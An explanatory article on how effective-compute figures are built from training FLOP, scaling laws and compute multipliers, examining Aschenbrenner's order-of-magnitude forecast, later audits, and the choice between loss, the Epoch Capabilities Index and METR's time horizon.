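# Adding algorithmic and post-training gains to compute growth: how effective-compute figures are made and why they are unreliable

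## What effective compute means

Researchers and forecasters use effective compute to express two sources of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) as a single number. Developers spend more computation on training AI systems, and they find better training methods that make the same computation go further. If a developer uses ten times as much computation as before, and a new method makes that computation go three times as far, effective compute has grown by a factor of thirty. Forecasters extend such totals into the future, and the best-known count is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). The idea is older, and *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) credits earlier work on image recognition, including a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown.

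### Training compute

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, numbers that training adjusts gradually. Large models have billions of them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each FLOP is one addition or multiplication.

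For the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, a rule of thumb gives the count:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues explain where the six comes from in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). To make a prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction and takes about twice as many operations, another 4N per token.

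In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*). The rule gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. This is an approximation because the rule leaves out some computation, such as the part that grows with the length of text the model processes at once. For Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, while Hoffmann and colleagues report 5.76 × 10²³. An error of an eighth hardly matters when comparing training runs whose compute differs by factors of ten or a hundred.

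The example covers pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Post-training is what developers do afterwards. They may train the model further on curated examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Post-training also includes methods that leave the parameters unchanged, such as a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining produces the intelligence and the other methods mostly harness it. Post-training can be very cheap for what it adds. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than a dozen such techniques and found that the extra training typically cost less than 1% as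 much as the original run.

### Loss and scaling laws

The standard measure of how well a model predicts text is its loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over text the model has not seen. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of ln 10 has a perplexity of 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Models rank in the same order by either measure.

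Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes and found that loss follows a power law in training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. Their exponent for well-allocated compute was about 0.050, which makes that factor 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, an 11% reduction in loss. They also pointed out that the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero.

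Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted their formula to more than 400 training runs, put the flattening into the formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The first term, E, is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training removes. It corresponds to the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that exists because a writer could have continued a sentence in more than one way. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from the runs.

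With a fixed budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The best choice minimizes L while holding 6ND equal to C. Under that choice the second and third terms shrink at the same rate as the budget grows, and the formula reduces to one in compute alone:

L(C) = E + K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β)

Most effective-compute calculations rely on this form of scaling law. Subtracting E from the loss and plotting the remainder against compute on log-log axes gives a straight line with slope −γ. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the slope differs between experimental regimes, and that the law is a local empirical model, valid over the range of data used to fit it.

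### The compute multiplier

Improvements in training methods can be reported in different units. One team might report that a new method lowered the loss by 0.05, and another that its method raised accuracy on a mathematics test by ten points. Davidson and colleagues proposed converting such results into training compute by asking how much more compute the old method would have needed to do as well.

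The procedure has three steps. Fix a level of performance. Find the training compute that each method needs to reach it. Divide the old method's figure by the new one's:

m = C_old / C_new

The result, m, is the compute multiplier, which much of the literature calls the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. If the old method needs five times as much compute to reach the same score, m is 5. Ho and colleagues use the same convention, calling one algorithm "two times better" than another if it gets the same result with half the compute. Both methods should run at their best, with the compute budget divided well between parameters and text. Otherwise the ratio also reflects a poor choice of model size.

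In practice the second step is where the work lies, because few laboratories will train an old method at great expense just to see how much compute it needs. They estimate the figure from a scaling law. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, did this on a small scale, to find out how much compute goes to waste when some training documents appear many times over. They first trained six models, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on text without deliberate repetition, and fitted the reference curve:

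L(C) = 2.365 + (6.647 × 10⁵)/C^0.317

Solving for C gives the compute that a repetition-free run would need for any given loss:

C* = (K/(L − E))^(1/γ)

They then trained a 344-million-parameter model with a tenth of its tokens drawn from repeated documents. That run cost about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the most harmful number of repeats, its loss was the one that the curve assigns to a repetition-free run of roughly two-thirds the size, so the multiplier was 0.67. (A multiplier below 1 means that the change made training worse.)

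Small differences in loss also correspond to large differences in compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Across the six model sizes, increases in loss of 2 to 4% corresponded to wasting 19 to 33% of the compute. For the same reason, a 1% shift in the estimated distance between a model's loss and the floor E changes the multiplier by about 3%. Six points are also barely enough to determine three constants, so Chudnovsky and colleagues treat their multipliers as point estimates.

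Large developers use the procedure too. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt its pretraining over nine months, fitted a scaling law to a series of small models, and compared the FLOP needed to reach the same level of performance. The new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model. This multiplier reflects the combined effect of changes to the architecture, optimization and data selection.

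As methods improve, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls this software progress. Many papers call it algorithmic progress, but that term is too narrow because some of the gain comes from better data.

### From the multiplier to effective compute

It helps to picture a graph with training compute along the bottom, on a logarithmic scale, and capability up the side. Each training method has its own rising curve. On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal factors, so a method with a multiplier of 3 has the same curve as the old one, moved to the left by the distance that represents a factor of 3. Epoch AI defines effective compute from this picture:

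effective compute = compute multiplier × training compute

It is the point on the bottom axis at which the old method's curve reaches the height that the new method has already reached.

One can also read the graph vertically. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes a fall in the compute needed for a given capability, which shifts the curve sideways, from a rise in the capability reached with a given amount of compute, which shifts it upward. When the two curves are parallel and rising, either shift implies the other. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is an exception. Epoch AI notes that it can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability without letting a developer who uses as much compute as the largest run so far go beyond that level.

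In terms of the scaling law, the new method's loss at compute C is the old method's loss at mC:

L_new(C) = E + K/(mC)^γ

The improvement is equivalent to a smaller K, with the floor E and the exponent γ unchanged. With the exponent that Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted, a multiplier of 3 would reduce the loss above the floor by about 29% for a run of any size.

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP using a method whose multiplier is 3 relative to some older method has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Forecasters usually do this calculation in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, where one OOM is a factor of ten. Taking the base-10 logarithm of a factor converts it to OOMs, and multiplication becomes addition. A factor of 3 is 0.48 OOMs, so the run's effective compute is 10^(25 + 0.48), or about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Growth over time works the same way. If the developer's previous model used the older method and 10²⁴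 FLOP, the larger budget adds 1 OOM and the better method adds 0.48, for a total of 1.48 OOMs, or a factor of 30.

Saying that this run "equals" 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the older method means that if the developer had used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the older method, the resulting model would have reached the same score on the chosen measure. That larger run probably never took place. The hardware still performed 10²⁵ operations, and that is what the developer paid for. The claim applies only to the chosen measure, and the two models might differ a good deal on others.

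### The assumptions behind a single number

A single effective-compute figure is meaningful only if four assumptions hold. Researchers can test each assumption by experiment or against data on past models.

1. The curves are parallel. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the multiplier as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. One number can replace the function only if f has the same value at every scale. If the curves spread apart, a multiplier of 3 from small test models could be some other number at 10²⁵ FLOP.

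2. There is one measure of capability. The procedure starts from a fixed level of performance, so somebody has to choose what to measure, and the multiplier belongs to that choice. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not be as useful overall as five times the training compute. More pretraining tends to help with tasks of many kinds, whereas an addition such as a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic.

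3. The reference model stays fixed. The run in the example has 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute relative to one particular older method. Measured against an intermediate method that is already twice as efficient as the older one, the same run has 1.5 × 10²⁵. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who takes one from each paper and compares them will find a change where there was none.

4. Gains combine by multiplication. Suppose that the multiplier of 3 came from a new architecture worth a factor of 2 and cleaner data worth a factor of 1.5. In OOMs, 0.30 and 0.18 add up to 0.48. The sum is right only if cleaner data saves as large a share of the compute with the new architecture as it did with the old. If both changes remedy the same weakness, whichever comes second has less left to improve, and the true total is below 3.

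## How forecasters combine the gains into one figure

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a good example of the method because he shows most of his working. In June 2024, when he had recently left OpenAI and was starting an investment firm, he called it "strikingly plausible" that AI models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He bases this on a calculation he calls counting the OOMs, which takes up the opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. He estimates how far AI advanced between two OpenAI models, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and asks whether developers would make as much progress again by the end of 2027.

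Aschenbrenner sorts progress into training compute, algorithmic efficiencies and unhobbling. Algorithmic efficiencies are improvements that give a better base model, meaning the model as it comes out of pretraining, for the same compute. Unhobbling is his word for changes that release abilities the base model already has in latent form, for instance by letting it reason in steps or use tools. His estimates, in OOMs, are these:

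| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| "Base" effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | from base model to chatbot; no total | from chatbot to agent; no total |

### The evidence for each term

For training compute, Aschenbrenner uses Epoch AI's estimates: about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Dividing GPT-4's figures by GPT-2's gives a factor of 2,000 to 10,000. He puts the lower end at 3,000, which gives the 3.5 OOMs. Either way, compute grew by nearly 1 OOM a year over the four years, about twice the long-run rate of 0.5 that he reports for frontier systems. He attributes the difference to OpenAI's unusual move from a smaller experiment to a whole datacenter in about a year,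 between GPT-2 and GPT-3. For the period after GPT-4, he looks at planned spending as well as the trend. He considers another 2 OOMs very likely and 3 OOMs plausible. The first would take a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, and the second would take one costing $100 billion or more.

The algorithmic rate of 0.5 OOMs a year comes first from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given performance on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, fell at about this rate from 2012 to 2021. For language models he cites a similar estimate by Ho and colleagues, and notes that it has wider error bars and misses some recent gains, because the leading laboratories no longer publish their algorithmic improvements.

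Aschenbrenner uses prices to fill that gap. At its release, GPT-4 cost users about as much per token as GPT-3 had at its own release, though it was far more capable. The cost of getting about half the problems right on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, fell "nearly 3 OOMs" in under two years. (In his notes he multiplies a 20-fold fall by a 30-fold one, which gives 600, or 2.8 OOMs.) These are costs of running a model, and he concedes that they may not match savings in training. He also cites some direct evidence on training efficiency, including a gain of 3 times or more from the better split between parameters and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues found, and a gain of about 6 times, at least at small scale, from a set of published adjustments to the transformer.

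Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic progress added 1 to 2 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The upper figure is four years at 0.5 OOMs a year. The lower figure reflects his reasoning that the interval may contain only about two years of algorithmic progress, because GPT-3 was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2 and OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022. For the four years to 2027, he extends the 0.5 rate to reach his best guess of 2 OOMs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the gain at about 4x a year, or 0.6 OOMs, which would give 2.4 OOMs over the same period.

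The evidence for unhobbling is a list of examples:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Raters liked a small model trained this way as much as an untreated model more than 100 times larger.
- Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning, can be worth more than 10 times the effective compute on mathematics and reasoning problems.
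- The survey by Davidson and colleagues typically found gains of 5 to 30 times on many benchmarks.
- METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested versions built on the same GPT-4 base model. The success rate on its tasks was 5% for the base model alone, 20% with the post-training GPT-4 had at release, and nearly 40% with later post-training, tools and scaffolding (software that organizes a model's work into steps).

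These numbers are in different units. METR's are success rates, and converting them to OOMs requires a curve relating success to compute. The factor of 100 is a ratio of model sizes. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, a model 100 times larger takes 100 times the compute to train on the same amount of text, and 10,000 times if the text grows in proportion. The same preference result could therefore represent 2 OOMs or 4. Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling the hardest category to quantify, and the chapter contains no yearly rate for it.

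### Which terms enter the total

Readers have disagreed over whether the total includes all three kinds of progress, and there are passages to support both views.

The sentence in which Aschenbrenner introduces his count supports the reading that it sums all three drivers: compute, algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling. He proposes to "trace the scaleup for each in units of effective compute", and "each" includes unhobbling. He describes unhobbling gains as "at least on a roughly similar magnitude" as those from compute and algorithms, and adds that algorithmic progress, with unhobbling included, may be the majority of all gains. In one place he makes the conversion himself. In the board game Hex, a smaller program given 1.2 OOMs more computation while playing could match one with 1 OOM more training compute. If language models behaved similarly, he writes, 4 OOMs more computation when answering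 might be worth 3 OOMs of pretraining. One summary of the chapter lists unhobbling as a component of effective compute and credits it with about 2 OOMs up to GPT-4. Nathan Delisle, who audited the forecast on the forum LessWrong a year after it appeared, assigned half an OOM a year to each of the three drivers. He also wrote that together they add about one OOM a year, although his three figures sum to 1.5.

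*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) takes the other view, that the total has two terms, and grades a forecast of 0.5 OOMs a year from compute plus 0.5 from algorithms. The caption to Aschenbrenner's main chart supports this view, since it describes a scaleup of base models only and notes that "'unhobblings' are not pictured". In his summary he gives 4.5 to 6 OOMs of "base" effective compute, which he defines as physical compute and algorithmic efficiencies, and then adds "plus major 'unhobbling' gains" without a number. In the next chapter he again counts 0.5 OOMs a year from algorithmic efficiencies "alone", with unhobbling on top.

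The ranges for compute and algorithms add up to exactly 4.5 to 6 OOMs for the past and 3 to 6 for the future, which supports the two-term view because it leaves no room for another term. The best guess of 5 is a little harder to reproduce, because two rates of 0.5 OOMs a year make only 4 OOMs in four years. One can reach 5 by adding the upper figure of 3 for compute to 2 for algorithms, or get close by counting the 4.8 years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner does not explain which he had in mind, but he rules out unhobbling as the source of the difference. To illustrate the 5 OOMs, he writes that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading laboratory in 2027 could train a model of that level in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, or 5.1 OOMs, and his note to the passage attributes the speedup to physical compute and algorithmic efficiency.

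In *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), a podcast interview published with the essay, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the removal of hobblings belongs on the same graph as scaling. Aschenbrenner answered, "The hobblings are just a separate thing," though he thought they would be huge if put on the effective-compute graph. Patel then asked what the vertical axis of such a graph would be, and Aschenbrenner suggested the score on some benchmark "or whatever".

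The published totals, including Aschenbrenner's 5 OOMs, multiply only compute and algorithmic efficiency, but his forecast also depends on unhobbling. He expects scaling to produce a more intelligent base model and unhobbling to turn it into an agent that can work alone for weeks. He warns that the result may be "merely expert chatbots" if unhobbling falls short.

### The sum with and without unhobbling

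Including the extra term changes the total substantially. The table below keeps Aschenbrenner's rates of 0.5 OOMs a year each for compute and algorithms, and varies only what unhobbling adds. His phrase "roughly similar magnitude" could mean that unhobbling contributes as much as either of the other terms or as much as both together, so the table has a row for each reading.

| Unhobbling, OOMs a year | All terms, OOMs a year | After four years | As a factor |
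|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4 OOMs | 10,000 |
| 0.5, as much as either term | 1.5 | 6 OOMs | 1 million |
| 1.0, as much as both | 2.0 | 8 OOMs | 100 million |

Each row's four-year total is 100 times that of the row above. The choice of row also changes forecast dates. An ability that requires 6 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4 had would arrive after six years at the top row's rate, four years at the middle row's and three years at the bottom row's.

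A comparison between two periods can still be valid without unhobbling if the forecaster leaves it out of both. Aschenbrenner does this when he compares 4.5 to 6 OOMs in the past with a best guess of 5 in the future and concludes that another jump of the same size is likely. His conclusion still assumes that going from chatbot to agent will add about as much as going from base model to chatbot did. A forecaster who added 2 OOMs of unhobbling to the future period alone would get 7 and expect a larger jump than the last one, but only because the two totals count different things.

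### Scoring the forecast afterwards

Delisle's audit, in June 2025, tested the drivers one at a time. Training compute was the only one Delisle could compare with estimates for individual models. He drew a trend line from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, rising half an OOM a year, and compared later models with it, mostly using Epoch AI's figures. xAI's Grok 3 was about 0.4 OOMs above the line. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 were 0.2 to 0.5 below it, and a speculative estimate put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 0.24 below. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training, was 0.76 below. Delisle suggested that counting various overheads could bring Behemoth close to the line, but that comparison would be fair only if GPT-4's figure included the same overheads. He found no usable estimates for OpenAI's reasoning models or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He concluded that half an OOM a year remained plausible.

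Delisle had no comparable record of models for algorithmic efficiency, so he based his estimate on published techniques. He used factors of 1.5 for better optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters), 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, and 1.2 for better data. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3.5 times, while more optimistic values give about 10 times. He spread the gains over 15 months and got 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, with a midpoint near 0.55.

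This support is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 had been out for 27 months by then and several of the techniques date from outside the 15-month window. Over 27 months, the same factors come to roughly 0.25 to 0.45 OOMs a year, which is below Aschenbrenner's rate. There is also no public record of which techniques the leading laboratories adopted. One commenter objected that many new optimizers are said to bring large savings, but few developers use them in big training runs. Delisle himself considered anything from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible, since he could not tell how much the gains overlap.

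Unhobbling was the hardest to score. Delisle estimated 0.56 OOMs a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9, and called the conversion from capability to compute heuristic and unrigorous. In one of his examples, the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to raise a model's success rate on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The audit records this as a 4.5-fold jump with no additional pretraining compute, but 4.5 is a ratio of two scores, and the compute multiplier could be much larger or smaller. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, a second 4.5-fold jump on that test is also impossible.

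The gains varied with the task as well. An OpenAI agent that operates a computer scored 87% on one test of web browsing and 58% on another, and some reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones on simple questions. Even if the other two drivers each grow at exactly 0.5 OOMs a year, Delisle's range for this one puts the four-year total anywhere from 4.8 to 7.6 OOMs.

Later reviews added little new measurement of the drivers. *A Two-Year Scorecard*, from June 2026, rates the pace of effective compute as "on track" based on Delisle's audit, and reports that individual models were scattered by about half an OOM either side of the trend. Half an OOM is a year's growth in compute at the predicted rate, so a single model is weak evidence about whether the trend is holding. In *How did Leopold do?* (2026), Jamie Harris had Anthropic's model Claude compare the essay's claims with evidence up to March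 2026. The comparison found that algorithmic efficiency was ahead of the forecast and tool use was on track, but that the "drop-in coworker" Aschenbrenner expected from unhobbling had not yet arrived.

Reviewers can check predictions about benchmarks much more easily. Aschenbrenner wrote that the best models scored about 60% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and that he expected models to master it within a generation or two. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) counts this as a success, citing scores of 88.4% for GPT-5 and 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These scores support his forecast of capability but cannot confirm the individual rates, because more compute, better pretraining and training in step-by-step reasoning would all raise them.

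### Why forecasters count this way

The method has advantages over a general impression that progress is fast, because forecasters must state a rate for each source of progress and name their evidence. Readers can then notice that two rates of half an OOM a year add up to 4 OOMs in four years, while the best guess is 5. A stated rate can also be proved wrong. The same scorecard states in advance that its verdict will change to "wrong" if the next generation of frontier models lands more than 1 OOM below the trend.

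Forecasters can also use OOMs to estimate when a constraint should begin to matter. In the interview, Aschenbrenner estimated that the available text, even with repetition, would support a model with at most 100 times GPT-4's effective compute. That is 2 OOMs, or two years of growth at the rate he projected. He considered this a serious reason progress might stall, and expected to know by 2025 or 2026 whether the laboratories had found a way around it.

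He also uses the unit to argue about when human-level AI will arrive. Nobody knows how much effective compute it requires, so he thinks forecasters should spread their uncertainty over OOMs instead of calendar years. He estimates that developers will add more than 10 OOMs this decade and then slow down sharply, as spending nears the limit of what the economy can support and the easy hardware gains run out. He therefore thinks the most likely date falls within the decade, even for someone who is very unsure about the requirement.

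Patel doubted that effective compute was the right unit. He compared it to forecasting the moon landing in the 1950s by adding up "effective jet fuel", with better engines counted as extra fuel. Rockets need fuel, but the total would have been an odd guide to the date. Aschenbrenner replied that, unlike jet fuel, compute has a well-established relation to results, and that by a rough calculation the scaling laws have held over 15 orders of magnitude. Patel answered that they held only for the loss on predicting the next token, whereas the forecast is about whether a model can do a researcher's job. Aschenbrenner pointed to benchmarks, where scores also rise with scale.

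## Choosing what to measure: loss, benchmark indices or task length

Patel and Aschenbrenner disagreed about what to measure on the vertical axis, a choice that every compute multiplier involves. Forecasters mostly use pretraining loss, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or METR's time horizon. The choice can change the answer a great deal. For example, OpenAI's models began to improve faster in 2024 when judged by ECI, but not until February 2026 when judged by loss.

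### Pretraining loss

Loss, the average of −ln p over the tokens of a test text, is called log-perplexity in OpenAI's and METR's reports. It is easier to picture when converted back to perplexity. GPT-4 has a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's test text, which is computer code. That is a perplexity of 2.5, or two and a half equally likely choices for each token. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.1. Nobody can tell from these numbers what a model will be able to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

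Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful as a measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss also requires no marking of answers. Its main weakness is that it doesn't capture anything that happens after pretraining. According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

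In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated the size of this gap for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to fit a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model. The formula fits well (R² = 0.90) and predicts that, of two models with equal loss released a year apart, the later one will score 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of the trend (95% interval 35 to 75%) came from something loss does not measure. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading closed models.

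Comparing losses across models also requires care, because loss is an average per token and developers divide text into tokens differently. For example, a model that splits a file into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.91 has a total loss of 910. A second model that predicts the file equally well but splits it into 950 longer tokens has the same total but a loss of 0.96. Ivanov removed this effect before comparing models. One way to do this is to divide the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens.

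Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A model trained on more code will predict code better, regardless of its other abilities. For this reason, when Patel and Han (2026) compared models trained on different collections of text in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss and accepted noisier results.

A model can be very capable despite a very high loss. Ivanov's example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives tokens containing Z a probability of zero, and −ln 0 is infinite, so its loss is infinite.

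### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No benchmark covers the whole history of language models. Early models score near zero on the difficult ones, and recent models score near 100% on the easy ones. Epoch AI's index puts models that took different tests on one scale. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index built on this principle:

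P(model i answers question j correctly) = σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a_j is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model two units above has an 88% chance. The fitting procedure estimates the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the results. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' results connect the tests they took. ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

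The formula does not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving every a_j. Epoch AI therefore sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 by convention, which makes one ECI point a twentieth of the difference between those models. Zero is arbitrary on this scale, so it would be wrong to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

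The spacing between ECI scores depends on the statistical model. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. This matters for claims of acceleration, because stretching the upper part of a scale can turn a straight line into one that bends upward.

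The index is also only as broad as the benchmarks behind it, and good benchmarks are easiest to write where a computer can check the answer. METR tested how much this matters using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades software repairs with automatic tests. METR's page of *Notes* reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing repairs by recent AI agents.

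ECI has a different drawback for effective compute, which is that it scores finished models, so its scores reflect post-training and how much the models reason before answering. A multiplier based on ECI therefore includes gains that one based on loss would leave out, and a forecaster who adds a separate term for post-training would count the post-training gains twice.

### METR's time horizon

METR expresses ability as a length of time. Skilled people do a large set of tasks, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. One can write the curve as:

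P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 0.6, the model completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of sixteen-hour tasks. The curve has the same form as Epoch AI's, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, but METR takes the difficulty from human working times, while Epoch AI estimates it from the models' results.

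Hours are much easier to understand than ECI points, but they are also easy to misread. A model with a 4-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 4 hours, so the figure does not mean that it can replace half a day of someone's work. Nor does it mean that the model runs for 4 hours. The scale itself also tends to produce exponential growth. *General capability* reports that the horizon is roughly 10 raised to a constant times the model's total score on METR's tasks. If that is right, the horizon of a model family that solves the same number of additional tasks each year will grow exponentially.

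Long tasks are expensive to create, and METR has had few of them. *How to game the METR plot*, written when Claude Opus 4.5 was new, counted 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the best models. One or two more successes on those tasks would have lengthened a model's horizon considerably.

METR has since added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Neither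 result could have been predicted from a time horizon based mainly on programming tasks.

### The loss records of late 2026

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of the base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. Developers rarely release such figures, and Pachocki acknowledged that these would help competitors. The losses were measured on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that the models had not seen in training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

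The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 was very uneven. As Mowshowitz reads the chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, although almost three years separated them. The larger GPT-4.5 did better, with about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. Steady improvement began with GPT-5.3.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the 13 models in METR's analysis of the data. The lines meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and just under one at the later rate. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model that also appears on the chart. The later line covers less than ten months, so its slope is much less certain than the earlier line's.

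Anthropic responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows the company's loss curve next to OpenAI's. (Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws.) Loss falls over time in both curves. Readers can compare the curves' direction and shape but not their heights, because OpenAI's test text is private and the two companies' models also differ in their tokens and training data.

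The two chief scientists, Pachocki and Kaplan, are debating whether loss could be used to limit the pace of AI development. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on levels of loss that they will not go below until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees two drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so developers would have an incentive to get more out of that stage, which has alignment problems of its own, as Lorica summarizes the argument. They could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train. The first drawback applies equally to effective compute measured by loss, because a developer could double its spending on reinforcement learning and produce a far more useful model without recording any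 gain in effective compute.

### Converting a fall in loss into effective compute

One could try to use the new records to calculate how much effective compute OpenAI gained. The calculation uses the scaling law from the first section, L(C) = E + K/C^γ, and has four steps.

1. Choose a reference method and train several models with it, using different amounts of compute. Score them on the same test text, and fit the floor E and the exponent γ.
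2. Subtract E from the older model's loss and from the newer model's loss. This gives each model's distance above the floor.
3. Divide the older distance by the newer one and raise the result to the power 1/γ:

   growth in effective compute = ((L_old − E)/(L_new − E))^(1/γ)

4. Divide by the growth in actual training compute. What remains is the compute multiplier, the part due to better methods and data.

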